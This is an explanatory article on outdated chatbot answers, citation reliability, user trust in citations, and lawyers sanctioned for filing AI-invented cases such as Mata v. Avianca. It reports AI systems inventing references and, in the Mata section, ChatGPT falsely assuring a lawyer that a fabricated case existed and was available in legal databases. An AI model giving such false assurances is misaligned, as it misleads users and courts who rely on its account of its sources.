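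AI models are more likely to search when a question contains a time word. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, 2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the tested models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of questions that contained a cue such as a year or "recent", but on only 77–82% of the rest. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of all questions, though it often chose "not enough information" instead of guessing.

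"Who is the Pope?" contains no such cue, and some questions depend on time in even less obvious ways. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, without search, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. The person asking might not suspect that the rules had changed, and the question contains no time words for a router to detect.

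Products also differ greatly in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns, a share that had risen over time. The researchers then sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Half of the prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, so these percentages can be used to compare the models but not to estimate everyday rates.

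Part of the variation comes from the instructions that companies write. OpenAI's o4-mini ran searches on 634 of the 1,000 prompts under its own search instructions and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. The model matters more, because o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did under the same instructions.

Searching every time would not fully solve the problem. In the same experiments, an AI judge rated GPT-5.3-chat's answers as more factual with search than without it, but rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's as slightly less factual with search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models less likely to decline to answer unanswerable ones.

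### What a search can bring back

An assistant that searches the web may find an old page. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot told someone worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. A 2013 report introducing Francis as the new pope would match "Who is the Pope?" about as well as a 2025 report on Leo.

If a search returns both old and new information, the model has to identify which is current. Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages about Vietnam's provinces together. Seven small models that had not learned of the provincial reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, and labelling each passage with its date cut this by at most four percentage points. The rate was 0–5% for five models that had learned of the reform, but these also differed from the others in size or provider, so the lower rate may have another cause.

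Even a successful search does not make the whole answer current. Amani and colleagues broke searched answers into separate claims and found that at least 15–20% of the claims had no support in any page the search returned. These probably came from training, and an AI judge rated them less factual than the rest. A sign that the chatbot has searched therefore doesn't tell the user which sentences came from the search. (Whether cited pages support the claims attached to them is a separate problem.)

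Old and current answers read alike because the same model writes them all. Facts learned in training have no dates for the software to display. For example, "the current pope is Francis" was correct for twelve years, and a model trained on text from that period may still say it.

### The EBU and BBC study

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The pope question was one of the 30. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and favoured those that most of the broadcasters had published something about, without selecting for difficulty. Each prompt also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

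Altogether, 271 journalists judged more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own to the broadcaster's reporting. They judged accuracy by the facts on the day of the answer, and counted an accuracy problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

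Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants. All four assistants had similar rates of major accuracy problems, at 18–22%.

The 20% covers invented details and altered quotations as well as old information. The study calls outdated information one of the most common problems and gives more examples, such as ChatGPT naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. But it does not report how many answers were out of date.

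The study's design limits what these figures show about ordinary use. The assistants were asked to favour one broadcaster, which few people do, and that request may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use against AI companies, which should have helped the assistants. The organisers fixed the questions well in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking stories, on which assistants tend to do worse. The judges worked for organisations with an interest in the result, since the EBU is pressing regulators to act on it. The study also covered only news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey use chatbots for news.

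The figures are also old, and the companies have since replaced the models tested, so the 45% should not be taken as a current error rate. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 repeat seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. Only the BBC's own set of answers can be compared over time. The share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement may have been larger than this, because the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants and the later one used only free versions.

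### Do users notice?

There is little direct evidence on this. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can tell answers from training apart from answers from search, and surveys of what people know about training cutoffs are also hard to find. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of people using a chatbot to deal with disinformation, reports that some participants noticed outdated or incorrect answers and trusted the chatbot less as a result. But people generally can't notice that an answer is outdated unless they already know the newer fact or check elsewhere.

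Few users appear to check answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest may never see the date on a source page. Checking a single answer sometimes took journalists in the EBU and BBC study several hours.

Explicit warnings can go unread as well. *Academ-AI* (2024) collects published papers that appear to contain undisclosed chatbot text, and 49% of them mention a knowledge cutoff, in phrases such as "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023". Neither the authors nor the editors removed these phrases. Because such phrases also reveal that a paper is partly machine-written, the 49% figure can't be generalized to all papers. But the examples show that some people copy a warning about old information without acting on it.

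The beliefs described earlier also suggest that users take old answers for current ones. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database has little reason to ask how old the answers are. A few WildChat users asked for code that matched the latest version of a library without supplying its documentation.

Experience may reinforce the assumption that answers are current, because most old answers are still correct. If an office changes hands at random times, once every five years on average, and a model's knowledge stopped a year ago, the chance that the holder has changed since then is 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 18%. A user who checks the old answer will therefore find it correct about 82% of the time. For a software library that changes incompatibly about once a year, the chance of an outdated answer rises to 63%, but the programmer is more likely to find out, because the code may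 fail when it runs.

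## Do users assume that citations have been checked?

When ChatGPT named the wrong pope, one of its links led to a Wikipedia article about a Finnish broadcaster. A reader who saw the link without opening it would probably have assumed that it supported the answer, because that is what citations mean in other writing. When a careful author cites a source for a claim, readers can infer that the source exists, that the author has read it and that it supports the claim. Human authors sometimes cite sources carelessly, but they know what readers will infer. A chatbot can produce a citation that looks the same when none of these three things is true. Which of them can be false depends on how the chatbot produced the citation.

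### How chatbots produce citations

A model without a search tool writes references from memory. It has learned what titles, author lists and journal names look like, so it can produce a convincing reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Even if the paper exists, the model did not consult it while answering, and the paper may not support the claim.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21% of the references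 it did give were invented. The task may have been harder than most, because 50 of the passages were published with an invented reference, and some of those may have no real paper that fits.

Even among references with a real title and a working identifier, only 52% had the right authors. The rest usually gave the correct first author followed by invented coauthors, so someone who searched for the title and found the paper would be wrongly reassured. The rate of invention also varies by topic. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders. A user who tests a chatbot on a subject she knows well may therefore get too favourable an impression. Invented cases in court filings, the subject of the next section, can arise in the same way.

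Software can also attach citations after the model has written its answer, by searching for pages that resemble the text. These pages exist and are usually on topic, but the model did not use them to write the answer. Whether they support the answer depends on how good the match is.

In many current products, the model writes its answer and citations with retrieved pages in its context. The cited pages nearly always exist, although Amani and colleagues found that up to 5% of cited addresses had not come from the search results. It is harder to tell whether the model used the page it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose page supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose page also influenced the statement. For example, a model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it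 learned in training, then cite any retrieved page that mentions Berlin.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a small open model. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. Copying words moved 9–15% of the citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported up to 57% for a larger model, but Khan and Bhuyan object that this count included only answers in which the copied words reappeared. The test shows how easily a superficial match can attract a citation,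 but because it uses altered passages, it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations name a page the model didn't use.

If a cited page supports the claim, it is debatable how much it matters whether the model used that page. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, want models to cite sources so that people can verify the answers, and a supporting page serves that purpose even if the model never used it. Wallat and colleagues reply, in effect, that readers in law and medicine may be unable to judge whether a complex document supports a claim, and so depend on the model having used it properly. Also, when software picks a page because it agrees with a finished answer, the citation gives readers little information about what other pages contain, though readers tend to assume that an author who cites a source has looked at others first.

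### Do citations raise trust?

Shaier and colleagues warned that people would trust a text more simply because it had citations, and would not examine each one. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested both predictions in March 2024. They recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

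The software added these citations by sending the finished answer to Google and taking the top results. The researchers call them "valid", though a top search result may not support the answer. Some participants instead saw random citations, which were links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was well within chance. In a regression that adjusted for participants' demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust. The evidence for this is weak because, given the size of the groups, an estimate of 0.13 could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The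 analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

A much larger experiment, with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults, supports this conclusion more strongly. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed participants Google's AI-written search summaries on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references increased participants' trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Invalid references, such as hallucinated or broken ones, had the same effect as valid ones. People without a college degree responded more strongly to references, but frequent users of AI responded about as much as everyone else.

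The added trust was unwarranted by the earlier test, because it did not change with the quality of the references. The usual ambiguity remains, since people who did not open the links could not have known they were bad. Ding and colleagues may have found a penalty for random links because a link from someone else's question can look irrelevant at a glance, whereas an invented reference can look appropriate.

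People's choices between answers show the same pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by people who compared pairs of answers from models with web search. Citations that supported an answer's claims made it more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.29, but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27.

Researchers judging answers in their own field seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), which collected similar votes from scientists, found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and found that the scientists preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. Unlike most chatbot users, scientists may recognize the papers an answer cites, which would let them spot a poor match without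 opening anything.

None of these experiments asked people whether they thought anyone had checked the citations. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation could raise trust for other reasons, either because it looks like an endorsement by the source or because people feel safer knowing they could check it. People who feel safer for this second reason have not assumed that the citation is sound, but if they never check it, they rely on it in much the same way as people who have.

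### Who checks, and what checking shows

In their experiment, Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), and 42% of those who saw citations did it at least once.

Hovering over a citation is a loose measure of checking it. The address that appears can reveal an unsuitable site, but not whether the page supports a particular sentence. People can also hover by accident. Of the people who saw five citations, 59 out of 101 hovered at least once, compared with 24 out of 96 who saw one. Five citations give people more to check, but also more chances to hover by accident. The measure also misses anyone who looked up the answer in another window. People probably verified well below 10% of the answers by reading a cited page.

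People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues draw on Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, and they interpret the result as people checking answers they already doubt. Checking could also have lowered trust, because participants could hover over a citation before rating the answer, and an unimpressive web address could have lowered their rating. Or something else could have caused both, since people check surprising answers more and trust them less, and cautious people may check more and rate everything lower. The researchers assigned citations at random but let participants choose whether to check them, so the data can't separate these explanations.

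Participants' ratings of later answers did not fall after they checked a random citation, which bears on the second explanation. If seeing an irrelevant address lowered trust at all, it seems to have done so only for that answer, though there were few such cases.

Li and Aral, by contrast, found that participants with more trust in AI answers clicked on them more often but spent less time on them. Adding references increased both clicks and time spent. The connection between trust and checking therefore depends on the setting and on what counts as a check, and frequent clicking is not good evidence that users are sceptical.

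### How often the cited pages exist and support the claim

Researchers have measured both of these things in systems from 2025 and 2026. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 addresses cited by ten systems to find invented links. They classed an address as hallucinated if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, so a real page that was never archived would also be counted. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report.

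In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then used another model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions.

| Study | Systems | Do the pages exist? | Do they support the claims? |
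|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems with search, mostly from 2025 | 3–13% of links apparently invented | Not measured |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94–100% of links worked | 39–77% of cited claims |
| Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, published September 2026 | 1–2% of links invented | 30–46% of all claims, by the citation next to them |
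| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | Not measured | About 57% of cited statements |

The pages that AI systems cite now nearly always exist, at least when the system has searched, but they often don't support the claim they are cited for. Agnoli and colleagues give the example of a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited.

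The figures for whether citations support claims are less certain than those for whether the cited sources exist. The 30–46% in Amani and colleagues' study is a share of all claims, including those with no citation next to them, and many of the other claims had support elsewhere in the search results. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may be more than it was meant to cover, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted their figure because their automatic classifier was too strict. They also mention an earlier study of non-medical questions that found only 11% of claims in AI Overviews unsupported. Even so, most of these results would be hard to reconcile with a failure rate of a few percent, as would the serious sourcing problems that journalists found in 31% of news answers.

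When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make more searches and other tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79% with two calls to 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Over 90% of the links worked and were on topic throughout, so the longest reports would have looked as well sourced as the short ones.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. Readers therefore can't treat sound citations as a sign that the rest of an answer is good.

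Results from developer interfaces may not apply to consumer products. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, gpt-5.4-mini cited 21 different websites in English when used through the developer interface, whereas ChatGPT cited 641. The model searched the web for only half of the requests. When it did not search, it still wrote a substantial answer but gave no citations, so a reader who noticed the missing citations could infer that it had probably not searched.

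### Why spot checks work less well as errors become rarer

Suppose a report has 20 citations and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 33%. If a reader checks three at random and finds nothing wrong, that only lowers the chance of a false citation in the report to 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%.

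If exactly one of 20 citations is false, a reader who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the reader would have to check 19.

The same three checks are much more likely to find a failure in a worse system. If 40% of citations fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If 2% fail, the chance is 6%. A few checks can therefore reveal a bad system but can't distinguish a good one from a very good one. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, a user would need to check about 150 citations and find no failures.

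Citation errors probably cluster, for instance in topics with little training data. Clustering makes any given report less likely to contain an error, but a reader who finds one false citation should expect more.

A system with a 2% error rate is still far better for users than one with a 40% rate, since a report with 20 citations would contain 0.4 false ones on average instead of eight. But users lose their main way of discovering the remaining errors. Someone who checks three citations per report would go through about 17 reports on average before finding a false one, and many people would reasonably stop checking before then.

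The remaining errors also take longer to find. A reader can spot a dead link in a second, but when a link works and leads to a relevant page, she has to read the page and compare it with the claim. By the 2026 measurements, chatbots are already close to the 2% case for invented links, while unsupported claims are still common enough for a few checks to reveal them if the reader reads the cited pages. Software can test every link, but judging whether a page supports a claim is harder to automate. A reader with time for only one check does better to check the claim she intends to act on than a random citation.

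## Why do lawyers keep filing cases that do not exist?

Few readers open the pages that a chatbot cites, but a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up the cases in a brief. An invented citation is therefore more likely to be discovered in court than almost anywhere else. Judges then ask the people who relied on it to explain themselves, sometimes under oath, so court records are unusually good evidence of what users thought a chatbot was doing.

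### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions to support the argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz's firm mostly worked in state courts, and its research service gave him limited access to federal cases.

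He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family but had never used. He later testified that he had taken it for a "super search engine", according to Judge Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*. So he assumed that if ChatGPT showed him a case, it had found that case somewhere.

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and ChatGPT produced general statements about the law without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Asking a search engine for more would have done no harm, but ChatGPT made cases up. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which it gave a citation to a real series of law reports.

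Schwartz had only excerpts of *Varghese*, so he searched for the full decision but couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought that ChatGPT must be finding the case somewhere, and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. This would have been reasonable if ChatGPT were a search engine, because a missing case would suggest a gap in the database he had searched. Because he misunderstood the tool, he explained away the failed search, which was the best evidence of his mistake.

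Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He relied on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and assumed that he had done the research properly.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together the excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca swore to them. The supposed text of *Varghese* begins with a woman suing over a man's death, then switches to a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called the text's legal analysis "gibberish".

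Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Anyone reassured by this reply would be wrongly assuming that ChatGPT had checked. Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange, and only the first describes misplaced trust in the reply. In May, he said the reply had falsely assured him that the case was real. In June, he said he had asked only after the judge raised the possibility of sanctions on 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was false.

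Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and each judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith rather than just careless research. He found it in Schwartz, who had not disclosed that he couldn't find *Varghese* and had given shifting explanations. He also found it in LoDuca, who had signed papers without checking anything and had lied about a vacation to gain time. Castel added that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine explains how the invented cases got into the brief much better than it explains why the lawyers were still defending them in late April.

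### Counting the cases

Many people expected the publicity to prevent repeats. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but two years later Willison (2025) called that hope naive. By then, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, listed 116 cases from 12 countries. The count reached 712 in December 2025, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The database showed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

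Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern invented citations, but the database also covers false quotations, misrepresented cases and invented evidence.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it contained 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court imposed a penalty, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where the entry gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000, though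 one case cost more than $110,000 in penalties and fees.

None of these figures measures how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. To calculate that, Charlotin would need to know how many filings people write with AI, which nobody records, and how many invented cases opponents and judges have missed. The count could also rise while the tools improve. If the share of briefs written with AI grew from 10% to 60%, and the chance that such a brief contains an invented case fell by half, the number of briefs with invented cases would triple.

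Lawyers' use of AI has spread. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Courts also often rule months after a filing, so a fall in decisions may reflect what lawyers were doing the previous year.

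One experiment gives some reason to doubt that free models steadily improve. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the models in free ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than those GPT-4o models and invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would contain about one invented citation on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check. The experiment covered only free models up to GPT-5.1, so Charlotin could still be right about later models and about the paid ones that many lawyers use.

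### Which lawyers get caught

The database doesn't record firm size, so Pfefferkorn looked it up for *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, using 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The court named the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

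Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers in small practices often have heavy caseloads and little support. Schwartz had a related problem, a limited research subscription. But the 90% figure doesn't show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file an invented case, because Pfefferkorn doesn't compare it with small firms' share of all court work. Large firms may also have staff who catch the errors before filing, so their lawyers could trust the same tools just as much.

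Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them in four cases within 30 days. They may not have known the risk by the second time, because courts take time to respond, and a lawyer could have filed several such briefs before anyone complained about the first.

### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* is based on court records from dozens of cases. Some of the lawyers had misunderstood the tool, as Schwartz had. One in California received a $10,000 fine for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were invented. He said he had not checked his legal sources because he did not know that generative AI often invents them. A lawyer in South Carolina blamed haste and "a naïve understanding of the technology".

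A lawyer in Louisiana said that she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI-assisted research. She had meant to use Westlaw's ordinary database. If her account is accurate, she knew that citations need checking but misunderstood the tool she was using to check them.

Other lawyers knew the risk. One in Washington, DC, admitted ignoring a warning from a Lexis AI product to check its citations. Lawyers in Michigan said they had a strict verification routine, but they did not follow it when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline. The Michigan lawyers had correct expectations of the AI system but failed to check its output. The Washington lawyer is harder to classify, because he also said he had never had a problem with the product. He may have known that it could invent citations but, after a run of good results, expected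 it to do so very rarely.

The lawyers most often blamed people who worked for them. In Florida, Arizona and Texas, lawyers said they had filed a draft by a paralegal, a hired brief writer or a clerk without checking the cases. Like LoDuca, they had misplaced their trust in a person. These accounts do not show whether the person who used the AI misunderstood it.

All these explanations come from people trying to avoid a penalty, who have a reason to claim ignorance rather than admit recklessness. Castel refused to believe that Schwartz had still trusted ChatGPT in late April. The excuse has also become less plausible with time. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the law librarian Carla Wale says she is surprised that lawyers still cite nonexistent cases after so much news coverage. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the lawyers were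 ignorant and how many were careless. We can't conclude that ignorance explains most recent incidents, since a lawyer who knows the risk can also skip a tedious check.

The search-engine assumption has become easier to make. In late 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Even so, someone who has typed a query into a real search engine has more reason than Schwartz had to expect the results to exist.

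### Products sold as the remedy

As a safer alternative, legal publishers offered lawyers research products that retrieve real documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these products matched their advertising. According to the study's 2024 preprint, Casetext had written of "eliminating" hallucinations and Thomson Reuters of avoiding them, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Lawyers who believed these claims were relying on what the vendors had told them, whereas Schwartz had relied only on his own assumption.

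The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered their plan before running the test. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that, by this standard, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

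The disagreement over these results is partly about what "hallucination" means. A product can cite only real cases and still fail the researchers' test by citing one for something the court never decided. LexisNexis's promise was about citations, so if read narrowly, it could still be true despite many of the failures. A busy lawyer would probably read "hallucination-free" more broadly. The researchers also chose their questions to probe the products, so the failure rates may differ from what lawyers see in everyday work.

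The products have changed since then as well. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. That is a good reason not to quote 17% or 33% as current error rates, but it doesn't show what the current rates are. Charlotin reviewed the sellers' marketing in 2026 and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Products sold to lawyers still appear in the database. Vaquill found them in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyers' entries that named a tool.

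### False quotations from real cases

A court-appointed lawyer used one such product for his main brief in *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal of a drug trafficker's sentence that the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided in April. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI platform. The authorities they then questioned were all real, but three of the brief's quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

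The lawyer said that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he then spent six hours working on it. He was unfamiliar with the program and had not properly checked its citations. The judges cited Magesh and colleagues when they warned that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from a trusted legal provider. They denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

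Looking up the case names would not have revealed these errors. A database search can catch only two of the five kinds of false citation that Liu and colleagues distinguish: a case that does not exist and a citation that leads to a different case. Someone has to read the decision to catch a wrong page number, a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling. A lawyer who has learned from *Mata* to check that cases exist could still file a brief like the one in *Farris*.

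AI can also invent facts about the trial itself. The New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over a brief with fabricated witnesses and testimony (KANW, 2026). The brief, filed in an appeal from a Las Cruces murder trial, attributed some of the invented testimony to a real witness, according to NetForLawyers. The lawyer had not adequately checked the brief against the trial transcripts. Searching a database of past decisions would not have exposed the inventions, because the evidence against them was in the trial record.

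### Why the signer is responsible

US courts could already deal with these filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer therefore has a stated contract with the court, and is still bound by it when a chatbot fails to meet the lawyer's expectations.

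There are practical reasons to hold lawyers responsible for the invented cases they file. An invented case wastes the opponent's and the court's time, and the client may lose the chance to make a real argument. The lawyer can usually prevent this by looking up the case, which Schwartz knew he could do for free. If a sincere belief in the tool were a complete excuse, lawyers would have a reason to avoid learning how it works. Lawyers are also responsible for work by human assistants, which is why LoDuca could not defend himself by saying he had relied on Schwartz.

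A lawyer's beliefs can still affect the penalty. In the federal circuit that includes New York, a judge who raises sanctions on his own initiative must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. If the opponent asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw the filing. Castel contrasted *Mata* with an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on a client's false sworn statement, because he had been given no reason to doubt it. Schwartz could have made a similar argument about the March brief more easily if he had not already searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, though the date of that search is unclear from the opinion.

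Courts also consider how lawyers respond when someone questions a citation. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, as Vaquill reports. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a more extreme example. A federal judge told a Cleveland lawyer to produce four cases that did not seem to exist, and she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. At the hearing, she offered three more cases with similar names or from different courts. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked, and he fined her $7,500.

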